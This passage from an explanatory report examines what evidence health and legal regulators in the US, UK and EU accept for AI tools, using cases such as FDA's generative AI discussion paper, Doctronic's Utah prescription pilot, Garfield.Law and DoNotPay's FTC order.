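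Trials are possible despite these obstacles. In *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* (2012), James Greiner and Cassandra Wolos Pattanayak randomly offered people in disputes over unemployment benefits free help from Harvard law students. The offer delayed cases, and they found no clear evidence that it improved people's chances of winning. A legal aid office could test a model similarly, by giving it to a random half of its lawyers and recording how many deadlines they miss, how long their cases take and how many of their tenant clients keep their homes.

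## What health regulators accept as evidence

Trials as large as Penda's are rare, so health regulators usually have to judge medical software on other evidence. General benchmark scores play only a small part. As of December 2026, neither the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) nor device law in Britain or the European Union treats a score on a test such as MedQA as enough to show that a product is safe and effective. The FDA is considering a formal role for benchmarks that would test the finished product rather than the model inside it. Many tools never reach a regulator, and a hospital that buys one of these may have only the seller's figures to judge it by.

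### FDA and the finished product

The FDA's requirements depend on what a product is for. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, quotes the agency's principle in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026): the FDA "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices." (GenAI, or generative AI, includes language models.) The same model could power an assistant that books appointments, which isn't a medical device, and a program that adjusts insulin doses, which is. The maker of the insulin program must state its intended use and supply evidence for that use.

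In December 2025, the FDA cleared a product from the company UpDoc. Innolitics describes it as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol. A MedQA score would be of little relevance to such a product, because the protocol limits the effect of the model's own medical knowledge.

FDA published a discussion paper on these products in August 2026, with 26 questions for the public. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is not guidance and sets no expectations for evidence. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice.

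FDA has traditionally tested software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but people can type anything into a chatbot. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes the agency's view that the range "may be too large for such testing to be practical." FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach modelled on how doctors qualify, since doctors aren't tested on every possible patient either.

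How much evidence a product needs would depend on how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could cause. Advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care is high risk. A product that gives chest pain advice would still be high risk even if its model scored 97% on MedQA. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA doesn't explain how much testing each level of risk would require.

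Benchmarking would come first. The paper lists ten abilities to test, including recognising emergencies, admitting uncertainty, asking follow-up questions, calculating doses and giving consistent answers to reworded questions. Exam-style benchmarks mainly cover one of the ten, clinical knowledge. The FDA also warns that public benchmarks may be contaminated, saturated or unrepresentative. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering whether independent organisations could run the tests and maintain the data, which would make contamination and favouritism less likely.

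Manufacturers would have to test the product as patients or clinicians will use it. This matters because a model's instructions and output format can greatly change its score, as they did in the Polish exam experiments.

The next step, "clinical confirmation", could take any of five forms. The last column draws on the evidence in earlier sections.

| Form of confirmation | How it works | What it can miss |
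|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The product processes information from past patients | Facts that nobody recorded |
| Shadow deployment | It runs in a working clinic, but its output doesn't affect care | Whether staff would follow good advice and reject bad advice |
| Standardised patients | Trained actors play patients | Details that real patients leave out |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge its output on real cases | Problems that are invisible in the notes |
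| Prospective study | Researchers plan the study in advance and follow the product's use with patients | Rare harms, unless the study is very large |

The FDA doesn't expect every product to need a prospective study. Where there is no single right answer, it suggests comparing the output with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with the work of a "median clinician". It would also allow a model to judge the answers, provided the judge is independent of both the product's maker and the developer of the product's underlying model. Independence would reduce a judge's bias toward its own model's answers, but not the bias toward long answers that most model judges share.

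The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects to the word "competency". It asks for tests of specific tasks, so that nobody infers a general, human-like competence from a good result. The objection is sound, although it would leave the Chamber's members, who include device makers and model developers among others, with less to prove. Doctors train under supervision, which makes up for the gaps in their exams. Models have no equivalent training, so clinical confirmation has to fill the gaps in their tests, and it can do so only for the tasks and patients it includes.

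Lenz (2026) argues in *Regulating a Moving Target* that a pass mark should follow from what a product has to achieve, but that FDA hasn't explained how makers should define that goal for a product whose outputs vary. Without a definition, a 90% pass mark would be as arbitrary as an 80% one.

### British and European rules

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has been using a programme called AI Airlock, launched in 2024, to work out what evidence these products need. Companies try out products under the agency's supervision, and the results inform its guidance. Taking part doesn't count as approval. The first group included a Philips tool that drafts the conclusions of radiology reports and an AutoMedica tool that answers clinicians' questions from national guidelines. An exam score wouldn't show how often the Philips tool invents a finding or the AutoMedica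 tool misstates a guideline.

EU device law also begins with the intended purpose. It puts most software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, which means that an independent organisation has to assess it before sale. The maker must submit a clinical evaluation, and EU guidance from 2020 divides the evidence for software into three parts. For a tool that predicts kidney failure from blood tests, they would be:

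- evidence that the blood results it uses are linked to kidney failure
- evidence that the software calculates the risk accurately and reliably
- evidence that its predictions are useful for the patients and clinics it is meant for

A benchmark designed for the product could support the second part. In some cases the maker may rely on non-clinical tests alone, but it must justify doing so, and the tests must still be of its own product. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports that FDA withdrew its similar guidance on 7 January 2026. Makers of regulated devices in the United States must still show that their products are safe and effective.

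The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring a score. Under Article 15, makers of high-risk AI systems must ensure an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state that level, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. High-risk systems include AI in devices that need independent assessment. The Act sets no minimum figure, but it calls on the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. Makers must also test against measures that they chose in advance and that fit the system's intended purpose, so a MedQA score would not suit a tool that summarises patients' records.

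Hospitals will get these declarations in August 2027 at the earliest, the date the Act originally set for medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duty to August 2028, and a month later it proposed changes under which these requirements would no longer apply directly to medical devices. The declared figures will also depend heavily on the scoring rule, as with the legal memos, so they will need careful reading.

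### Tools that no regulator reviews

In 2016 the US Congress exempted some decision support software from FDA oversight. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the software must meet four conditions: it must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, it must advise a health professional rather than a patient, and it must let that professional independently check the basis for its advice.

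FDA widened the exemption in practice when it revised its guidance in January 2026. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) describes the revision as a more expansive reading of the law, issued without public comment and without naming AI. For example, FDA may choose not to enforce device rules against a tool that turns a radiologist's findings into a summary and a suggested diagnosis, if a health professional stays involved and the tool doesn't analyse the scan itself (Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026). McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) concludes that more products can now go on sale without FDA review.

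The exemption relies heavily on the professional's ability to catch mistakes, which proved an unreliable safeguard in Penda's first study.

Tools that write notes or summaries often fall outside device rules too, so hospitals have to judge the seller's claims themselves, which can be hard. For example, Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a product that summarised patients' conditions and treatment, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general investigated and alleged that the company's accuracy figures were probably wrong and might have misled hospitals.

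The two sides settled in September 2024. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine. It agreed to define any such figures it advertised and explain how it had calculated them, or to have an independent auditor check them. It also had to tell customers about known harmful uses of its products.

An error rate of one in 100,000 is very hard to prove. If reviewers check *n* summaries and find no severe errors, the highest error rate consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is about 3/*n*. To show a rate of one in 100,000, they would have to check 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. At five minutes each, that is 25,000 hours of work, or more than 12 years for one person. A hospital can spot the problem without an investigation by asking how many summaries the company checked, who checked them, and what counted as severe.

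Honestly reported results may also fail to hold at another hospital. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an early program from the records company Epic that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was a statistical model, not a language model. The usual measure of such programs is the chance that they give a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition a higher risk score than one who doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83, but outside researchers found 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays.

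Part of the score may have come from doctors' suspicions. In another evaluation, the program scored 0.62 on all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, but 0.47 when researchers excluded predictions made after signs that staff were already planning treatment. A program that mostly detects what doctors have already noticed can score well without helping them. A language model's score could be inflated in the same way if the model reads doctors' notes.

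*RESPClinBench* (2026), a benchmark for lung medicine, advises hospitals to test the exact model version and settings they will use, start with trial runs that don't affect care, record inputs and outputs, and repeat the tests after each update. A large hospital could do this, but a small clinic may lack the staff and data.

### Doctronic's prescription renewals in Utah

Utah acted on a figure supplied by a company. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot in which Doctronic's AI system renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions, without a doctor approving each one. The agreement relaxed state rules and was not an FDA authorisation. According to Politico, Doctronic gave the state data from 500 urgent care cases in which its system's treatment plans matched those of clinicians 99.2% of the time.

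The state and the company added several safeguards. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs and excludes painkillers that can be abused, drugs for attention deficit disorder, and injections. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system can renew those prescriptions on its own. The system passes uncertain cases to a doctor, and Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers the system.

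A match in 99.2% of 500 cases means four mismatches. Allowing for chance, the true mismatch rate in similar cases could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2%. This is decent evidence that the system's plans for urgent care patients seldom differ greatly from clinicians' plans, at least by Doctronic's standard for a match. That standard may have been generous. The company's own paper on 500 urgent care visits gives the same 99.2% for treatment plans, but the leading diagnoses matched in only 81% of visits. Some of that gap may arise because different diagnoses can lead to the same treatment, such as rest and fluids for two viral infections. But a language model also did part of the comparing.

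The figure is much weaker evidence about renewals. Urgent care patients usually have a new problem, whereas someone renewing a blood pressure drug already has a treatment. The system's main task is to notice the few people who should not simply continue, such as a woman who has become pregnant or a man whose kidneys are failing. High agreement could hide complete failure at this task. Suppose that 1,000 people request a renewal and a doctor would refuse 20 of them:

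| Invented system | Agreement with the doctor | Unsafe renewals stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Approves every request | 98.0% | 0 of 20 |
| Stops 18 unsafe renewals and 30 safe ones | 96.8% | 18 of 20 |

The system that agrees with clinicians less often is far safer. Utah would learn more from the share of unsafe requests that Doctronic's system stops and the number of safe ones it delays. Urgent care cases can't provide either figure. Measuring agreement also assumes that the clinician's plan is correct, although clinicians make mistakes.

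The review of the first 250 renewals is better evidence because it tests the finished product on the actual task and patients. But 250 renewals is a small sample for finding rare errors. If one renewal in 500 were dangerous, there would be a 61% chance that none of the first 250 was. Doctors would need to keep checking a sample of renewals after the system starts working alone.

### Proposals for a smaller role for benchmarks

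Zhang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, that developers should use benchmarks only to identify promising models early on, and never to justify putting one into use. They point out that some models with top scores have failed at related clinical tasks, and some with modest scores have helped patients. They want more prospective studies, and policies that reward companies for carrying them out.

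*Position* makes claims of different strength in two versions of its abstract. In one, benchmarks "fundamentally cannot establish deployment readiness"; in the version on the conference's page, they "often tell us very little" about it. The first claim is easier to defend, because a test can be informative without being sufficient. Even the use of benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues accept requires scores to rank models reasonably well, which MedQA scores no longer do for the leading models.

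Raman and colleagues, whose analysis of the experiment with members of the public appeared earlier, propose a way to see which benchmarks are relevant. In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, they suggest that each benchmark should come with a "BenchmarkCard", on which its makers answer standard questions about what they tested. A buyer then checks each answer against the planned use. Doctronic's figure would look like this:

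| Question on the card | Comparison in urgent care | Does it hold for renewals? |
|---|---|---|
| What is the intended use? | Planning treatment for urgent care patients | No, these patients already take the drug |
| Does the AI make the final decision? | No, a clinician treated the patient | No, the system decides once doctors have reviewed the first 250 |
| What outcome did the test measure? | Agreement with the clinician's plan | Only partly, since what matters is whether the drug is still safe and useful |

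The card would have shown Utah officials at a glance that the figure came from a different task. But it relies on honest answers, and Raman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether such cards improve decisions.

They also propose "staged evaluation", which starts with the gaps that a card reveals. For a renewal system, researchers would first collect a sample of real requests and measure how much accuracy falls on them. If it falls a lot, the developer improves the system before further testing. Researchers then decide which assumptions about people's behaviour matter most, such as whether patients will tell a program about side effects when prompted, and test those in experiments or trials. This order saves money because a system that fails on real requests never reaches an expensive trial.

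Raman and colleagues answer the objection about cost by noting that the early tests need only a few samples from the planned setting. But they also estimate that about half of the fall in the public experiment comes from what happens after the model answers, and testing that requires people, sometimes thousands of patients.

### Monitoring, and the cost of waiting

Opponents of strict requirements argue that trials can't keep up with the technology. A trial may take two years, while developers replace their models every few months. A report by the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) with the American Medical Association notes that many systems described in the medical literature no longer match those in use. All three models in the experiment with members of the public were obsolete by the time the results appeared. Innolitics adds that the cost of studies before release can bankrupt a company.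 It recommends monitoring instead, and it sells help with that monitoring.

Delay can also harm patients, though only if the tool works, which a trial is meant to find out. The best estimate from the Penda trial was five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients. If that estimate is right and applies elsewhere, a health system with a million such patients a year would have 5,000 avoidable failures for each year it waited. But the trial's margin of error also included one extra failure per 1,000, in which case immediate release would cause 1,000 more failures a year.

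FDA is considering accepting more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. In September 2025, it had already asked for ideas on measuring how devices perform in use, as Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes. According to Medical Device Network, FDA's view at the time was that tests on past data and fixed benchmarks give a baseline but are not designed to predict how a device behaves in changing, real conditions. FDA received more than 100 replies, according to MedTech Dive. Patients wanted stronger reporting, while device companies opposed new requirements.

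Lenz doubts that FDA will make the trade, because it has offered similar flexibility for other devices but has been reluctant to grant it in practice. However, a pilot called TEMPO, announced in December 2025, allows some digital products for chronic conditions to reach patients before FDA authorises them, while their makers collect data.

Benchmarks may be more useful for monitoring than for approval. Once a trial has shown that a product works, its maker can rerun the same tests after each model update to check that nothing has got worse. This relies on much weaker assumptions than inferring clinical performance from an exam. But the tests have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 95% to 93%, a maker would need about 2,200 cases in each round if it used new cases every time. Reusing the same cases would usually require fewer, but the maker might then train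 on them.

Rerunning a benchmark also can't detect changes in how people use the product. At Penda, the tool prevented more errors after coaching and other changes, although the model stayed the same. It could prevent fewer if staff became tired of alerts, and someone would have to review real cases to notice.

Health systems can gather evidence with less delay by introducing a tool first at some clinics chosen at random. Patients at those clinics get any benefit early, and the other clinics provide a comparison. If the developer updates the model during the rollout, the results describe the service as a whole, which is closer to what a hospital is buying than any one version of the model.

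## What legal regulators and courts accept as evidence

Legal regulators supervise lawyers and law firms rather than their tools. The maker of a program that drafts contracts for lawyers can therefore usually sell it without showing any official its LegalBench score or other test results, whereas the maker of a program that calculates insulin doses has to satisfy a health regulator first. Lawyers who use the contract program have to check its work and are responsible for its mistakes.

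### The lawyer's duty to check

In July 2024, the American Bar Association (ABA), whose model rules most states base their own on, explained how lawyers' duty of competence applies to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. Lawyers who use these tools need a reasonable understanding of what they can and can't do. They may breach their duty if they rely on a tool's output without appropriate checking. How much checking is appropriate depends on the tool and the task.

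One of the ABA's examples comes close to a benchmark. A lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of long contracts may not have to read them all if the lawyer has checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set against the contracts and found them accurate. This is a much better test than an exam score, because it uses the actual tool on the actual task. But the ABA doesn't suggest a sample size. By the 3/*n* rule from the previous section, a lawyer who checks 30 summaries and finds no errors can be confident only that the error rate is below about 10%, which could still mean 100 faulty summaries in a set of 1,000 contracts.

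The ABA also suggests that a tool designed for legal work may need less checking, particularly if the lawyer has had good experience with it. There is little evidence for this. In Vals AI's 2025 comparison, ChatGPT answered research questions about as accurately as the specialist products, although they provided better sources.

ABA opinions are advisory, and each state sets its own binding rules. Texas's ethics committee gave similar advice in Opinion 705 in February 2025. According to the Colorado Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel's *OARC Update November 2025* (2025), the Colorado Supreme Court was taking public feedback on amendments that would explicitly address AI, including in the official comments on competence.

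Courts apply the same principle to filings. In May 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft any part of a filing or that a person had checked whatever it drafted. The federal appeals court for the region considered a similar rule but dropped it in June 2024, noting that lawyers already had to check their filings. In England, the High Court warned in *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025) that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, and that those who don't could face penalties as serious as contempt of court.

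None of these court requirements depends on how well the model scores. A lawyer who cites an invented case can't excuse it by showing that the model got 88% on LegalBench. If lawyers caught every error, a better score would save them time but make no difference to clients. In practice they miss some, as this invented example shows:

| | Drafts with a serious error | Errors the lawyer catches | Documents sent out with an error |
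|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, careful lawyer | 10% | 90% | 1% |
| Better model, careful lawyer | 2% | 90% | 0.2% |
| Better model, trusting lawyer | 2% | 50% | 1% |

A better model gives clients no extra protection if the lawyer trusts its reputation and checks its work less carefully. Nobody has measured how lawyers' checking changes as models improve.

### Tools that people use without a lawyer

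The duty to check doesn't help a tenant who asks ChatGPT about an eviction. A preliminary report for the Utah Supreme Court's 16 January *Workgroup Meeting* (2026) notes that lawyer discipline offers no remedy to people harmed by AI tools sold directly to the public.

Rules against the unauthorised practice of law might apply to AI models. Utah's rule, with some exceptions, allows only licensed lawyers to apply the law to another person's circumstances. EDRM's *Colorado policy could shield AI from complaints regarding unauthorized practice of law* (2026) describes a lawsuit that the insurer Nippon Life filed in March 2026, alleging that ChatGPT does this and that OpenAI is not a lawyer. Because such rules restrict who may give legal advice regardless of its quality, a perfect bar exam score would not be a defence.

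Authorities rarely enforce these rules against software, and some have begun to say when they won't. In September 2025, Colorado's lawyer regulator adopted a three-year policy of not prosecuting providers that involve a lawyer, tell users that they aren't lawyers themselves, explain how they handle private information and take reasonable steps to limit errors. The policy doesn't cover cases that could lead to imprisonment or the loss of parental rights, and it sets no minimum accuracy.

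Utah may go further. An August 2026 draft, prepared for the September meeting of the Utah Supreme Court's working group, would exempt legal software that carries three warnings: it isn't a lawyer, conversations with it aren't privileged, and it can make mistakes. The draft cites a Texas law that exempts software with a clear statement that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice. It calls the law recent, but Texas passed it in 1999, when legal software mostly filled in forms.

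Such warnings are the same for every product, so users can't tell from them how often a particular product makes mistakes. "This tool can make mistakes" is true of a program that gets one deadline in a thousand wrong and of one that gets one in three wrong.

### The authorisation of Garfield.Law

Regulators sometimes examine an AI service itself. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, the first law firm there to provide its services purely through AI. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. Law360's *SRA OKs 1st AI Law Firm In Bid To Broaden Access To Justice* lists prices of £2 for a polite reminder, £7.50 for a formal letter before a lawsuit and £50 for the documents that start one.

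Approval took eight months, as the Law Gazette reported. The SRA looked at how the firm would check the quality of its work, keep information confidential and avoid conflicts of interest. It also wanted safeguards against particular failures:

- Garfield cannot propose case law, where the SRA considers the risk of invented material high.
- It takes a step only after the client has approved it.
- The firm supervises and monitors the system, with closer oversight of claims in the period after launch.
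- Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance.

The SRA mentioned no benchmark or accuracy figure when it announced the decision. It reduced the need for one by keeping the task narrow. The system can't propose cases, so it has no opportunity to invent them, and claims for unpaid invoices follow much the same steps each time. A LegalBench score would add little, since the benchmark mostly tests American law and contracts.

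Client approval is a limited safeguard. A builder can spot a wrong amount on an invoice, but probably won't notice that a claim names the wrong company in a group. The firm has to catch that kind of mistake through its own checks, and the SRA hasn't said how many errors a firm could miss before the regulator would intervene.

### DoNotPay's missing tests

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used advertising law against DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC (2025), the company had not tested whether its documents and advice matched a human lawyer's, and had not retained lawyers to check their quality. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and agreed to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers.

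The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued in January 2025 and due to last 20 years, comes closest of the legal decisions here to defining acceptable evidence. DoNotPay may not claim that its service performs like a lawyer unless the company has "competent and reliable evidence". This means tests or other research based on the expertise of professionals in the field. Qualified people must have conducted and evaluated the research objectively, using methods that the profession generally accepts as accurate.

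A bar exam score would probably not be enough. The profession accepts the exam for people who have also been to law school, and it doesn't test whether a program can write a good demand letter for a particular customer. A more relevant test would have DoNotPay and practising lawyers write letters for the same 200 customer disputes, then have other lawyers assess the letters without knowing who wrote them. Even that might not clearly meet the second condition, because legal experts often disagree about broad questions of quality and no method of rating AI's legal work is generally accepted.

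The order also binds only DoNotPay and concerns what the company claims, so DoNotPay could sell an untested service if it described the service modestly and accurately. Combined with exemptions based on warnings, this gives companies a reason to promise little instead of testing their products. Utah's draft would leave consumers' other legal remedies in place, but a person who couldn't afford a lawyer may not be able to afford a lawsuit over bad advice.

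### Complaints in Utah and Arizona

Utah has tried measuring harm after legal services launch. In August 2020, its Supreme Court opened a "sandbox" in which companies could offer legal services that the usual rules forbid if they reported data. The sandbox is authorised until August 2027, according to the Utah State Bar's *Utah Legal Services Innovation Office*.

Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel (2025), in *An Interim Evaluation of Utah’s Legal Regulatory Sandbox*, counted 76,216 services up to January 2024 and only 14 complaints, nine of them about a defined harm. Three audits found no substantial harm. These are reassuring figures, but what they imply depends on how many harmed clients complain:

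| Share of harmed clients who complain | Clients harmed, given nine complaints | Rate of harm |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9 | 1 in 8,468 services |
| One in 10 | 90 | 1 in 847 |
| One in 100 | 900 | 1 in 85 |

The true share could be very low. One of the three harms on the Utah State Bar's *Sandbox Complaint Form* is failing to exercise a legal right through ignorance or bad advice, and a client who never learns of a right won't complain about losing it. Other harms take years to appear, such as a badly drafted will that may cause no trouble until the client dies. Cornett and colleagues say the data on quality are extremely limited and that nobody systematically collects equivalent data for ordinary lawyers, so there is no normal rate to compare with.

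The sandbox also provides almost no evidence about large language models. Lawyers delivered or supervised most of the services, and the one company authorised to work with little or no lawyer involvement never launched. By the time models could do complex legal work, people were already using them directly, without anyone applying to the sandbox. *Legal Innovation After Reform* (Engstrom, Knowlton and Ricca, 2025) reports that participation had fallen from 39 companies in 2022 to 11. The preliminary report drafted for the Utah working group's January 2026 meeting lists relying on complaints alone as something to avoid, because the sandbox's experience did not support it.

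Arizona lets people who aren't lawyers own law firms. The programme isn't specifically about AI, but it shows how much complaint data can miss. Engstrom and colleagues found little sign of harm to consumers in either state they studied, and only two Arizona firms had faced formal discipline. LawNext's *Arizona Republic Investigation Finds Consumer Harm, Loopholes and Conflicts of Interest* (2026) reports that journalists who interviewed clients and read court records found more than a dozen firms accused of harming clients or breaking consumer law, for instance through illegal automated calls.

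Knowlton replied that she had seen no data on whether these firms harm clients more often than other firms. That is a fair point, and accusations aren't proof. But the Stanford team's measure for Arizona was published disciplinary orders, which could not have shown most of what the newspaper reported. Arizona's chief justice told the paper that the court lacks the capacity to monitor firms all the time. The Arizona Supreme Court's *2026 Administrative Orders* (2026) record that the court amended the programme's rules in March 2026.

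### AI used by judges

The EU's AI Act departs from the general pattern by regulating some legal tools directly. It classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to help judges research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. Systems for administrative work, such as removing names from judgments, are not considered high-risk. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk requirements, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

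The same research program could therefore be high-risk when a court buys it but not when a law firm does. Under the Article 15 duty described in the previous section, the maker would have to state the accuracy of the court's version, but it could sell the law firm's version without an accuracy figure. This makes some sense, because a judge's mistake binds both sides, while an opposing lawyer may expose a law firm's mistake.

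Accuracy will be hard to define for such systems. A developer can check whether a system finds the right statute, but many cases reach a judge because reasonable lawyers disagree about the answer. LegalBench excludes such questions by design, so a high score would be weak evidence of how well the system handles them.

### Tests before launch

Review by lawyers protects only people who have a lawyer, and complaints come after the harm is done. Testing a tool before launch on the task it will perform could fill some of the gap. *Prosecutorial Guidance and Non-Prosecution Policies* (Bednarz, Byram and colleagues, 2026) mentions a family law chatbot that couldn't see the facts of users' cases and reached only 60% accuracy, which made it too unreliable to launch. A test on general legal questions might have missed the problem, because such questions include the facts.

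Bednarz and colleagues recommend regular testing and monitoring, in proportion to the risk. Some of the people they consulted, including regulators, doubted that a lawyer's involvement, which Colorado requires, is a good proxy for accuracy. Involving a lawyer also raises costs. A direct test of a tool that helps tenants answer eviction lawsuits could use several hundred past cases, described in the tenants' own words. Housing lawyers would count the missed defences, wrong deadlines and invented rules, and note how often the tool asked for facts the tenant had left out.

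Legal regulators are poorly equipped to run these tests themselves. Utah's sandbox had two full-time staff and a volunteer board, with no technology experts. The state's separate AI office has five staff and has overseen only three companies since May 2024. An independent testing organisation, like the ones the FDA is considering for medical products, could spread the cost across states. Without one, regulators would mostly have to trust the companies' own results.

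### People who have no lawyer

The strongest argument against demanding such evidence is that doing so could keep useful tools from people who have no other help. Bednarz and colleagues report that more than 75% of civil cases in US state courts involve at least one side without a lawyer. They estimate that to give every household with a legal problem some help, American lawyers would each have to increase their free work from about 30 hours a year to more than 900. New York is considering a ban on legal advice from chatbots. The ban could shut down two tools that help tenants with poor housing conditions and unreturned deposits.

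This changes the standard a tool has to meet. Suppose 1,000 tenants face eviction, 200 of them have a good defence, and only 40 would raise it without help. A chatbot that got 140 of them to raise it would still fail 60 people, an error rate that would be unacceptable in a law firm, but 100 more tenants would have a chance of staying in their homes. If it also persuaded 100 of the other 800 to fight hopeless cases, some of those might lose a settlement that would have given them time to move. To judge the chatbot, a regulator would need to know how many more tenants raised a good defence and how many fought a hopeless case because of it, and a LegalBench score doesn't measure either.

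The claim that AI is "better than nothing" also needs testing, because people without a lawyer still have court websites, free forms and search engines. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, members of the public named medical conditions more accurately with their usual sources than with a model. AI as Normal Technology argues that AI could make legal work cheaper to produce without making it easier for clients to get the results they want. For example, if landlords can also file lawsuits more cheaply, tenants may have better paperwork but still be evicted just as often.
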